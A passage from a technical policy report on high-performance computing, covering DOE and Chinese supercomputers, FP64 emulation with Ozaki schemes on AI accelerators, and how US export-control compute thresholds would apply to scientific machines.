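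Los Alamos has taken the quicker approach of installing a finished commercial model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for use by scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Later that year Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network. Because this work is inference, a limit on training alone would not affect it. A limit on all large-scale AI would affect it, unless it exempted general-purpose models used by weapons scientists.

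### The Genesis Mission and its machines

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which made the combination of AI and simulation national policy. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* describes a single platform that connects the computers, data and experiments of the department's 17 laboratories. In July 2026, Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* put the mission's funding at $5 billion. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

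The table lists the main machines that the department has announced since October 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000+ AMD MI355X | AI and simulation, half of it for paying users | Running; 14th on the November TOP500 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Open science and AI | Expected in 2028 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell (planned) | AI for science | Not among the TOP500's ten fastest |
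| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Weapons work | Full deployment expected in 2027–28 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Open research and AI | Full deployment expected in 2027–28 |

Lux came first, though later than planned. TechInformed gave early 2026 as the target and put the combined cost of Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion. By July AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October, and in November *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the machine was live. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) had announced it as a system for "large-scale AI training and distributed inference", but it is also capable of simulation. OLCF gives its peak as 20 exaflop/s in FP8 and 317 petaflop/s in FP64, a ratio of 63 to 1. For El Capitan the ratio is 16 to 1 with the matrix units and 32 to 1 without them.

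This shift towards AI has not yet made FP64 slower in practice. Lux scored 221 petaflop/s on HPL, or about 55 trillion FLOP/s per chip, compared with about 40 trillion for El Capitan. Lux's newer chip has gained much more speed in the formats that AI uses. Simulations can use those gains only if they tolerate low precision or use emulated double precision, which the Genesis Mission partly relies on.

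Oak Ridge also allocates time on Lux in a new way. Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. AMD, which is paying part of the cost, gets the other half for its own development and for public or private partners who pay for access and may keep their results private. Partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. At a third of the chips' peak FP8 speed, that minimum would provide about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7 percent of what Dash's trillion-weight model would need. AMD's entire half would provide about 70 percent in a year.

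A science exemption would therefore be hard to apply to Lux. The machine belongs to a national laboratory, stands next to Frontier and is part of a government science initiative, so a rule based on ownership or location would exempt all of it, even though a company could use the paid half to train a commercial model. Drafters could exempt only the half that serves the Genesis Mission, but the two halves share the same nodes, and OLCF says the partition sizes will change with demand.

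The Energy Department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, in October 2025 as a joint project with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. It would have 100,000 Blackwell chips. At the rates Mary lists, their combined peak would be 4 exaflop/s in FP64 and 225 exaflop/s in FP16. The FP16 figure is about five times El Capitan's peak, but the FP64 figure is lower than El Capitan's peak with matrix units. The main reason to build a machine like this is to run AI, even if scientists are the ones using it.

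The weapons program is making a similar choice. NNSA (2026) describes Mission and Vision as machines for both simulation and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Los Alamos was to receive the first Vera Rubin CPU server for testing in summer 2026. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for such systems, said the work with Nvidia had focused on needs the market had neglected, such as fast memory and support for complex applications. The laboratory evidently still has some influence on its suppliers, although it was adapting a commercial platform rather than ordering its own chip.

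### LineShine, a supercomputer without accelerators

China built the fastest machine on the TOP500 without AI chips, while American laboratories were buying them. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL. It also leads HPCG, but its 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP is less than half El Capitan's score.

The two machines are unusually easy to compare because they have almost the same number of processors with almost the same FP64 speed. The figures for LineShine come from Dongarra and TOP500.

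| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 45,360 LX2 | 44,544 MI300A |
| FP64 per processor (trillion FLOP/s) | 60.3 | 61.3, or 122.6 with matrix units |
| FP16 per processor (trillion FLOP/s) | 241 | 981 |
| Fast memory per processor | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Speed of that memory | about 4 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| Power during HPL | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |
| HPL operations per joule | 52 billion | 61 billion |

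LineShine's processor runs FP16 only four times as fast as FP64, because it lacks the extra low-precision circuits that AMD added to the MI300A for AI. Lacking them doesn't lower LineShine's HPL score. Although its processors have slower memory than El Capitan's, LineShine also beats El Capitan by 26 percent on HPCG, probably because of its network and software. Japan's older Fugaku, which also has only CPUs, scores a third as much as Frontier on HPL but still beats it on HPCG.

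These results are good evidence that large simulations don't need AI chips. They fit with analyst Addison Snell's comment about El Capitan in insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) that in science "high-precision, deterministic computing is still paramount". They also weaken the energy-efficiency argument that led American laboratories to GPUs, since LineShine does only 15 percent fewer operations per joule than El Capitan.

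But the LX2 is a CPU only in a broad sense, because LineShine's designers have in effect moved the useful parts of an accelerator into it. Each of its 304 cores runs at a low clock speed and has vector and matrix units, and the package includes the kind of fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The software supports PyTorch, the most common toolkit for neural networks, and can automatically turn suitable calculations into matrix multiplications. Dongarra describes the system as a machine for both simulation and AI. Its FP16 peak of 11 exaflop/s equals that of about 11,000 H100s. In INT8, which suits inference, it reaches 40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, nearly half of El Capitan's rate. An agreement that exempted every computer without accelerators would exempt LineShine despite these capabilities.

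LineShine's users also want to use AI. By June 2026 they had made 14 submissions related to the Gordon Bell prizes, several using AI and others using low-precision arithmetic. An Earth-system model with a grid of about 1 kilometre simulates 1.73 years of atmosphere per day. It calculates some small-scale processes with neural networks, which reduced the computation by 62 percent. A drug search screened 10 trillion candidate compounds in 22.6 hours. A machine-learning program guided the search, and slower physical simulations were used to correct it from time to time. Other teams train networks with billions of weights to predict the forces between atoms.

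The machine also runs more traditional work. One team simulated the magnetism of 1.34 trillion atoms in a crystal of iron and germanium. Another simulated turbulence near a wall for 1.5 million time steps, storing its data in FP32 and doing the most sensitive calculations in FP64. This classic physical simulation therefore no longer needs double precision throughout. The Earth-system model would need much more computation without its neural networks.

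LineShine may also be weak evidence of what other countries could do. Its designers began work in 2023 with the backing of a large state that had strong reasons to avoid American chips. Dongarra notes that nobody has disclosed who makes the processor or which manufacturing process they use. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the result reflected China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI. A university or a weather service must choose from what chipmakers sell. If an agreement restricted AI chips and left scientific computing to chips like the LX2, most countries would first need to find a supplier for those chips.

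### The TOP500 in November 2026

The November 2026 TOP500 list suggests that scientific computing has been losing ground in the hardware market. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest number ever by a wide margin (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware while traditional supercomputers get lower priority.

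This explanation is plausible because both kinds of buyer now compete for the same accelerators and memory. In June, 277 of the 500 systems had accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier. But turnover on the list is only indirect evidence of a shortage. Laboratories buy large machines every several years, and Discovery, Mission and Vision are all due later. The speed needed to enter the list also rose in November, so some owners were still adding capacity.

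Owners also choose whether to submit a result, and most companies with large AI clusters don't. Microsoft's Eagle is the only cloud system in the top ten. Chinese centres have entered few large machines in recent years. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the November list. LineShine had not appeared on any list before it took first place. The parties to a compute agreement would have to compile their own register of machines, including commercial and classified ones.

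## Double-precision results from AI arithmetic, 2024 to 2026

Laboratories that buy accelerators now choose from chips designed mainly for AI, and on many of these chips double-precision (FP64) performance has stalled or fallen. Since about 2024, researchers in Japan and at Nvidia have found practical ways to compute FP64 results from the low-precision numbers that AI chips handle fastest. This emulation works well for dense matrix multiplication, but how much other scientific work it can support is disputed, and Nvidia and AMD have designed their next chips around different answers.

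### Chip speeds by number format

The table lists peak rates in trillions of operations per second, with matrix-unit rates where those are higher. INT8 is a format for whole numbers from −128 to 127.

| Chip | Native FP64 | FP16 | FP8 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 150 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 |
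| AMD MI300A | 122.6 | 981 | 1,961 | 1,961 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2,520 | 5,030 | 5,030 |
| AMD MI430X (due in 2027) | 288 | – | – | – |

*Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) compiles the rates for the B200, B300 and Rubin. The H100's FP64 rate comes from Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*, and the MI355X rates come from *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs*. All the rates are for dense matrices. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and Argonne National Laboratory's training slides, *ATPESC MP Landscape* (2026), list some of these higher rates for the B200.

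From the H100 to the B200, peak FP64 speed fell by 45 percent while FP16 speed more than doubled. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* warned that many customers would pay more for less FP64 performance. With the B300, Nvidia raised the FP4 rate from 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second and cut the FP64 rate to less than a fiftieth of the H100's. Matching the FP64 peak of 2.7 exaflop/s that El Capitan reaches without its matrix units would take about 2.3 million B300s. Rubin restores native FP64 to 33 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia also lists up to 200 trillion for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication.

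AMD first moved in the same direction. The MI355X, used in Oak Ridge's Lux, has a lower FP64 peak than El Capitan's MI300A but 2.6 times its FP8 peak. AMD then reversed course with the MI430X, which it projects will reach 288 trillion operations per second in native FP64 and 9,200 trillion in FP4. These figures are engineering estimates, and the chip is not yet on sale.

### Ozaki Scheme I

Emulation usually relies on one of two methods named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. Scheme I works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to calculate 1,234 × 5,678. It cuts the numbers into the slices 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and multiplies every pair:

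- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts in units of 10,000
- 12 × 78 = 936 and 34 × 56 = 1,904, which count in units of 100
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts in units of 1

Adding the small products in their proper places gives 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the exact answer. Each small product is exact, so the accuracy depends only on how many slices the machine uses.

For two matrices the method has four steps:

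1. Put all the numbers in each row of the first matrix, and in each column of the second, on a common scale, so that they become long whole numbers.
2. Cut each of these into 8-bit slices. The leading slices of all the entries form one INT8 matrix, the next slices form another, and so on.
3. Multiply the slice matrices in pairs on the INT8 units. These units add their products in 32 bits, which leaves room for sums of about 131,000 products without any rounding.
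4. Shift each result to its proper place and add the results together.

FP64 numbers have 53 significant bits, which take seven slices. Multiplying two of them slice by slice gives 49 products, but many are too small to affect the digits FP64 keeps. In the decimal example, leaving out 34 × 78 changes the answer by only 0.04 percent. With *s* slices, *s*(*s* + 1)/2 products remain, or 28 for seven slices, so one FP64 matrix multiplication becomes 28 INT8 multiplications. This can still save time, because a B200 is about 120 times as fast in INT8 as in FP64.

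Earlier versions needed eight slices and 36 multiplications because every slice used a bit to store its own sign. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, recovered those bits by carrying 1 into the next higher slice when a value is too large for INT8. For example, 200 doesn't fit in INT8, but 123 × 256 + 200 equals 124 × 256 − 56, and both 124 and −56 fit. This reduces the number of multiplications by 22 percent.

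### Ozaki Scheme II

In 2025, Ozaki, Yuki Uchino and Toshiyuki Imamura proposed Scheme II, which replaces slices with remainders. To calculate 123 × 45, for example, the machine divides both numbers by each of a set of small numbers, called moduli (here 29, 31 and 7), and keeps only the remainders.

| Modulus | Remainder of 123 | Remainder of 45 | Product of remainders | Remainder of the product |
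|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7 | 16 | 112 | 25 |
| 31 | 30 | 14 | 420 | 17 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

According to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, exactly one number below 29 × 31 × 7 = 6,293 leaves remainders of 25, 17 and 5 when divided by 29, 31 and 7, because these three moduli share no common factor. To find it, the machine uses a fixed helper number for each modulus. The helper for 29 is 5,859, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 29 and 0 when divided by 31 or 7. The helpers for 31 and 7 are 2,233 and 4,495. The machine calculates 25 × 5,859 + 17 × 2,233 + 5 × 4,495 = 206,911 and divides by 6,293. The remainder is 5,535, which is 123 × 45.

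The moduli have to be large enough for the answer. With the same three, 123 × 52 = 6,396 would come out as 103, with no sign of an error. For matrices, Scheme II therefore begins by choosing the scale:

1. Multiply each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, and drop whatever remains after the decimal point. The scale must keep every possible result below half the product of the moduli, which leaves room for negative numbers.
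2. Calculate the remainders of every entry for each modulus. With moduli up to 256, the remainders fit in INT8.
3. Multiply the two matrices of remainders for each modulus on the INT8 units.
4. Rebuild each entry of the answer with the Chinese Remainder Theorem and undo the scaling.

Almost all the error comes from the digits dropped in step 1. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, and Uchino and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 14 moduli. Each modulus needs only one INT8 multiplication, so Scheme II needs about half as many multiplications as Scheme I. The advantage grows with precision, and for 100-bit inputs Scheme I needs 91 multiplications while Scheme II needs about 27.

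### Versions for FP8

Nvidia cut both INT8 and FP64 speed on the B300 and Rubin, which made the INT8 versions far less useful there. Researchers had already adapted Scheme I to FP8 in 2025. But an FP8 number has only about four significant bits, so at four bits per slice, FP64 would take 14 slices and 105 multiplications.

Scheme II was harder to adapt to FP8. The E4M3 version of FP8 represents every whole number from −16 to 16 exactly but skips some larger ones. Remainders fit in that range only if the moduli are no larger than 32, and the product of all suitable moduli is less than 2⁴⁸, far below the 2¹⁰⁶ that FP64 requires. In 2026 Uchino and colleagues solved this by allowing larger moduli and splitting each remainder into two small parts.

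Take remainders of 200 and 150. The chip can write them as 13 × 16 − 8 and 10 × 16 − 10. Multiplying the parts in the usual way would take four products, but a shortcut called the Karatsuba method needs only three:

- high parts: 13 × 10 = 130
- low parts: (−8) × (−10) = 80
- sums of the parts: (13 − 8) × (10 − 10) = 0

Subtracting the first two results from the last gives −210, the sum of the two products that the chip did not compute. The answer is 130 × 256 − 210 × 16 + 80 = 30,000, which is correct.

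Some moduli can be perfect squares, such as 1,024 = 32². If the chip splits remainders into multiples of 32 plus a small part, the product of the high parts is a multiple of 1,024 and leaves no remainder, so the chip can skip calculating it. This allows larger moduli, so 12 are enough for FP64. Each modulus needs three multiplications, and choosing the scale needs one more, for a total of 37.

Dividing a chip's speed in a format by the number of multiplications that emulation requires in that format gives an upper limit on the chip's emulated FP64 speed. The table shows these limits in trillions of operations per second.

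| Method | Multiplications | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | – | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| Scheme I, INT8 | 28 | 161 | 5 | 9 |
| Scheme II, INT8 | 14 | 321 | 11 | 18 |
| Scheme II, FP8 | 37 | 122 | 122 | 473 |

On the B200, INT8 is clearly the better choice. On Rubin, standard INT8 emulation would be slower than native FP64, while the FP8 version could in theory be 14 times as fast. Real programs fall short of these limits because converting the numbers and rebuilding the answers also take time.

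Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, treats all versions of Scheme II as one family and searches for the version that needs the fewest multiplications in each format. The search produced an improved FP8 version and the first FP6 version. On three Blackwell chips, the INT8, FP8 and FP4 versions all ran faster than native FP64. The largest speedup was 83 times, on the B300, reaching about 100 trillion operations per second, fairly close to the limit in the table.

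### How many slices are enough

FP64 numbers can differ widely in size, but slicing puts a whole row on one scale. If a row contains both 1,000,000 and 0.001, most digits of the smaller number lie beyond the seventh slice, and the program loses them. The loss matters if the smaller number is later multiplied by a large number. Early software left the user to choose the number of slices, and a wrong choice could ruin the result without warning.

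Schwarz and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia, automated the choice. For each row and column, their software estimates how many extra bits it needs:

extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among the products

The exponents are base 2. If a row and its matching column both contain 2²⁰ and 1, in that order, the products are 2⁴⁰ and 1. The formula gives 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, because the small numbers are multiplied together and their product hardly affects the sum. If the column contains 1 and 2²⁰ instead, both products are 2²⁰, and the formula gives 20. With one more bit for safety, the software then needs 53 + 20 + 1 = 74 bits, which takes ten slices and 55 multiplications, almost twice the usual 28.

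Checking every product would take too long, so the software divides rows and columns into blocks and uses only the largest and smallest exponents in each. This can overestimate the number of bits needed but never underestimates it. The software switches to native FP64 if emulation would need too many slices, the matrix is too small to benefit, or the data include infinities or invalid values.

The team checked accuracy with tests that James Demmel and other mathematicians had designed to expose weak methods. One uses matrices whose entries vary over a huge range. With a fixed number of slices, emulation's errors grew large as the range widened. With the automatic switch, the errors stayed as small as those of native FP64, but in the hardest cases this was because the switch had changed the calculation to native FP64. Another test measures how errors grow with matrix size. Emulation met the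 strictest of three standards without ever switching to native FP64, though the entries were random numbers between 0 and 1, which are fairly easy to slice.

The checks added less than 10 percent to the running time. With the checks, emulated multiplication was up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on the GB200, a data-centre Blackwell chip, and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card with little FP64 hardware. Much of the difference is due to the RTX Pro 6000's slow native FP64.

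QR factorisation, a standard step in solving equations and fitting data, was a more realistic test. On the RTX Pro 6000, it ran up to 3.7 times as fast as in native FP64, with similar accuracy. Most multiplications needed eight or nine slices. When the team fixed the precision at 55 bits, errors grew gradually with matrix size.

Unlike ordinary FP64, emulation also gives results that don't depend on the order in which the chip adds the products. An inspector who reran a declared matrix multiplication could therefore expect the same digits if both runs used the same method and settings.

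### Results in whole applications

NVIDIA added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix calculations, in October 2025, and added Scheme II in November 2026. Programs that use the library benefit without changes, according to NVIDIA (2026). Scheme II reaches up to 147 trillion operations per second on the GB200 and 175 trillion on Rubin, respectively 3.9 and 5.5 times the speed of native FP64. Rubin's INT8 units could not reach 175 trillion operations per second at the rate Uchino and colleagues list. Rubin also has a new number format, TI16, which speeds up both schemes and presumably accounts for much of Scheme II's speed on that chip.

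Whole programs usually gain less. NVIDIA tested CCSD, a quantum-chemistry method that calculates the energy of molecules very accurately. With emulation at full FP64 accuracy, it ran twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. If only matrix multiplication sped up, then matrix multiplication had taken about 60 percent of the original running time on Rubin. Combining emulation with lower precision where the chemistry allowed it raised the speedups to 5 times on Rubin and 3.5 times on the GB200.

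NVIDIA also tested BerkeleyGW, which calculates how electrons in a material respond when they gain energy. The program uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them normally takes four real-number multiplications, but a new method takes only two. Combined with Scheme II, this method gave speedups of 6.6 times on Rubin and 3.9 times on the GB200 over native complex multiplication.

Researchers outside Nvidia have also tested emulation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and a centre in Pittsburgh, used it in LSMS, a program that calculates how electrons behave in metals and other materials. Their tool intercepted the program's matrix multiplications and sent them to the GPU in emulated form, so they did not have to rewrite the program. Accuracy depended on both the number of bits and the mathematical properties of the problem, and the team could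 adjust the precision to suit. These results support using emulation in existing codes but suggest that one setting will not suit every problem.

Argonne National Laboratory is studying when emulation is safe and when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* mentions possible "hidden" drawbacks that depend on the data, such as the range of values in a matrix. The Nvidia team's QR test used random matrices, but real simulations may produce much wider ranges.

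TACC already includes emulation in the specifications of Horizon, which opened to early users in November 2026. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 160 petaflop/s from the FP64 hardware of Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs and about 288 petaflop/s for matrix multiplication with the Ozaki method. In May, TACC's director had put a question mark after emulation in a list of Horizon's capabilities (Stanzione (2026), in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*). The 288 petaflop/s figure equals 72 teraflop/s per GPU, about half of what NVIDIA reports for Scheme II, so it is probably for Scheme I. If so, the newer Scheme II software could roughly double it without new hardware.

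### The dispute over native FP64

AMD argues that emulation suits too little scientific work to replace FP64 hardware. It claims that Ozaki methods fit less than 10 percent of supercomputing workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X*, 2026). In June 2026 Joseph George, who runs AMD's AI and supercomputing business, said the company would not give up FP64 in the near future because simulation and several other fields could not compromise on precision (TechNews, *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略*, 2026).

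Nvidia says many simulations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on dense matrix multiplication. Both companies have products to sell, but both could be right, because a minority of programs can use a lot of machine time. AMD's point seems stronger for weapons codes. Faster dense multiplication would do little for runs like Hill's fusion-capsule simulation, which spend most of their time on the sparse systems of radiation diffusion. It would also do little for codes that mostly perform separate calculations, such as reaction rates, in each cell, because these use the chip's ordinary FP64 units.

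AMD's figure for memory use is plausible. Scheme II with INT8 stores 14 one-byte remainders for each 8-byte number. If the program also keeps the original, it needs 22 bytes, or 2.75 times as much memory. Software can use less by converting one block of the matrix at a time. But in *Ozaki scheme*, Lockwood considers memory a serious problem because many simulations already fill the chip's fast memory.

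The strongest case against FP64 hardware comes from Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese computing centre that runs Fugaku. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, June 2026) extends the argument for emulation from dense matrices to work limited by memory speed. Matsuoka argues that when a chip spends most of its time waiting for data, extra arithmetic adds almost no time. A program could read an FP64 number, split it on the chip, and do the FP8 calculations while the next numbers arrive. The program must not write the pieces back to memory, because that traffic would cancel the benefit.

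Matsuoka's example is a simple simulation step that updates each cell from its own value and those of its six neighbours, performing about half an operation per byte read. The B300 can read 8 terabytes per second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but its FP64 units manage only about 1.3 trillion. Emulation could in principle make up the difference. Rubin doesn't have this problem, because its memory supplies 22 terabytes per second, enough for 11 trillion operations, and its native FP64 rate is 33 trillion. Matsuoka's argument therefore matters most for chips like the B300, which have almost no FP64 hardware.

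Matsuoka concedes some exceptions. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a list of values uses each matrix entry only once, so converting the entry takes more work than it saves. With current software, he would leave these multiplications to native FP64 units. Even the B300 may have just enough of those units, because memory speed limits the chip to about 1.3 trillion operations per second on this task. It typically has to read an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position for every two operations.

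The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves and is common in turbulence and materials codes, is a harder case. Matsuoka estimates that emulating it on the B300 would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as memory speed alone would require. Emulation would still be somewhat faster than using the chip's own FP64 units, but much slower than a balanced chip could be. He proposes hardware changes to close the gap, including restoring the INT8 speed that Nvidia removed. Lockwood describes another Nvidia approach that replaces the Fourier-based method in some fluid simulations.

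Most of Matsuoka's case is a performance model, and he has promised measurements for a later part. The model has already changed considerably. Engineers at Nvidia pointed out that it left out the work of converting each number, and including this work reversed his conclusion for sparse matrices. He had also used an FP8 speed for Rubin that was less than a quarter of the official one. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, but a laboratory would take a large risk by buying a machine based on the model alone.

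Ill-conditioned problems magnify small errors. Emulation handles them better than iterative refinement does because it carries out the original algorithm at full precision, but it has to use extra slices or switch to native FP64. That switch causes the largest slowdown on the chips where emulation is most useful. On a B300, it could make a multiplication dozens of times slower.

Critics also object that emulation does not fully follow IEEE 754, the standard for how computers round numbers and handle special cases. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge this about their software, which treats negative zero as ordinary zero and sometimes doesn't produce the "not a number" result that FP64 would give after an invalid operation. A code that relies on that result as a warning could miss an error.

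The matrix units in recent GPUs don't follow the standard either. Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, reports that they round and add differently between makers, and even between generations from the same maker. Software cannot remove these differences. Integer multiplication is exact on every chip, so INT8 emulation could make results easier to reproduce on different hardware.

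### What the laboratories are buying

The US government is pursuing more than one approach. Matsuoka writes that the Genesis Mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for FP64-accurate science on AI hardware. Yet Discovery, the mission's planned flagship at Oak Ridge, will use the MI430X, according to AMD (2026). AMD expects that chip to be 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A on four scientific benchmarks. Peddie (2026) notes in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* that these projections come from engineering models and preliminary targets.

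Solstice, the planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, depends much more on emulation. If it uses GB200s, its native FP64 peak will be about 4 exaflop/s, and Scheme II could raise this to nearly 15 exaflop/s for dense multiplication. With B300s, its native FP64 peak would be only 0.12 exaflop/s, less than Summit had in 2018. FP64 work on dense matrices would then hardly be practical without emulation.

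Los Alamos has chosen Rubin for Mission, its next weapons supercomputer. Without matrix units, each Rubin chip has about half the FP64 speed of an MI300A, but its memory is four times as fast. Codes that spend most of their time on radiation diffusion could therefore run considerably faster on Rubin, even without emulation. AI companies also want fast memory, so their demand for it has helped the weapons laboratories.

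### Shared instructions, different programs

A chip emulating an FP64 matrix multiplication mostly runs INT8 or FP8 matrix instructions, which AI programs also use. Heavy use of the matrix units therefore doesn't prove that a machine is running AI, as CoMet had already shown on Summit. A treaty limit on low-precision arithmetic would also slow chemistry and materials codes that had come to depend on emulation. The TI16 format on Rubin could become an exception if scientific programs use it and AI programs don't.

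Emulation also makes native FP64 speed a poor guide to what a chip can do for science. Under Adjusted Peak Performance, the 2006 export formula, a B300 would score 0.36 WT, less than half the old licensing limit for countries such as China and India. With emulation software that anyone can install, the same chip multiplies FP64 matrices at about 100 trillion operations per second, which would raise its score to 30 WT if the formula counted emulated operations.

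Simulation programs remain quite different from neural networks. An emulated multiplication reads and splits FP64 numbers, repeats a multiplication of the same size a dozen or more times, and combines the results into FP64 numbers. A neural network passes low-precision results straight from layer to layer. Simulations also spend time on steps other than multiplication, and each node mostly exchanges data about the edges of its part of the grid.

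Memory traffic also differs, at least for now, because sparse solvers still spend most of their time reading FP64 values. If Matsuoka's methods work in practice, some simulations that now barely use the matrix units would use them heavily for FP8 work while still reading memory at full speed. Their workload would then be less like training than like a language model answering a single user, which also reads a lot of memory for each calculation.

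## Rules and draft agreements that count AI computing power, 2022 to 2026

Adjusted Peak Performance, the US export measure of 2006, excluded arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, but the US government began counting such arithmetic again in 2022. Later rules and proposals set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model or for the capacity of a whole cluster. National laboratories use the same accelerators as AI companies, so these thresholds can also cover the laboratories' machines unless the drafters exempt them.

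### Operations multiplied by bit length

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required licences for exports to China of the most capable chips, the computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that it had wanted to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing both "advanced weapons modeling" and advanced AI. The 2022 rule used one chip threshold for both purposes, so a Chinese weather service needed the same licence as an AI company.

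The rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Multiplying by bit length makes the result depend much less on the number format. For example, Nvidia's B200 is twice as fast in FP8 (8-bit) as in FP16 (16-bit), so the result is 36,000 in both formats.

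Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, so the company offered Chinese customers a version with the same arithmetic and slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the condition about links. The score also got its present name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a formal definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, and the factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and also at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip area. The second threshold covers small, dense chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

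The table applies the formula to several chips, with rounded scores. LineShine's total INT8 rate gives the highest score for its LX2 processor.

| Chip | Machine | FP64 score | FP16 score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | Summit, Sierra | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | – | 4,300 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI300A | El Capitan | 7,800 | 15,700 | 15,700 |
| Nvidia B300 | – | 80 | 36,000 | 56,000 (FP4) |
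| LX2 | LineShine | 3,900 | 3,900 | 7,100 (INT8) |

El Capitan's chip would exceed the 4,800 threshold on its FP64 arithmetic alone. AMD's planned MI430X would score about 18,400 in FP64, nearly four times the threshold. A manufacturer therefore couldn't keep a strong scientific chip outside the rule by removing its low-precision circuits. Even the LX2 exceeds the threshold because of its INT8 speed.

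### The rule for supercomputers

The October 2022 rule also restricted parts for supercomputers in China. BIS used the longer formats to define a supercomputer, as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64 or 200 petaflop/s in FP32 within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Racks 6.5 feet high would fill that volume on 6,400 square feet of floor. Exporters who know that a processor will go into such a machine need a licence, even for many ordinary processors they could otherwise ship freely.

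Hardware can fall below the chip threshold and still meet the definition of a supercomputer. Sierra's V100 chips each score well below the threshold, but together they gave the machine a peak of more than 100 petaflop/s in FP64. A Chinese copy would have counted as a supercomputer if its builders had fit it into a small enough space.

The volume limit keeps the rule from treating every computer on a large site as one machine. It excludes fewer clusters as chips get faster, since about 1,500 H100s now reach 100 petaflop/s in FP64 and fit into a few dozen racks. The FP32 alternative has also become more important, because a cluster with almost no double-precision hardware can qualify as a supercomputer through it. Reaching 100 petaflop/s in FP64 would take some 83,000 B300s, but about 2,700 would reach 200 petaflop/s in FP32, at roughly 75 trillion operations per second each.

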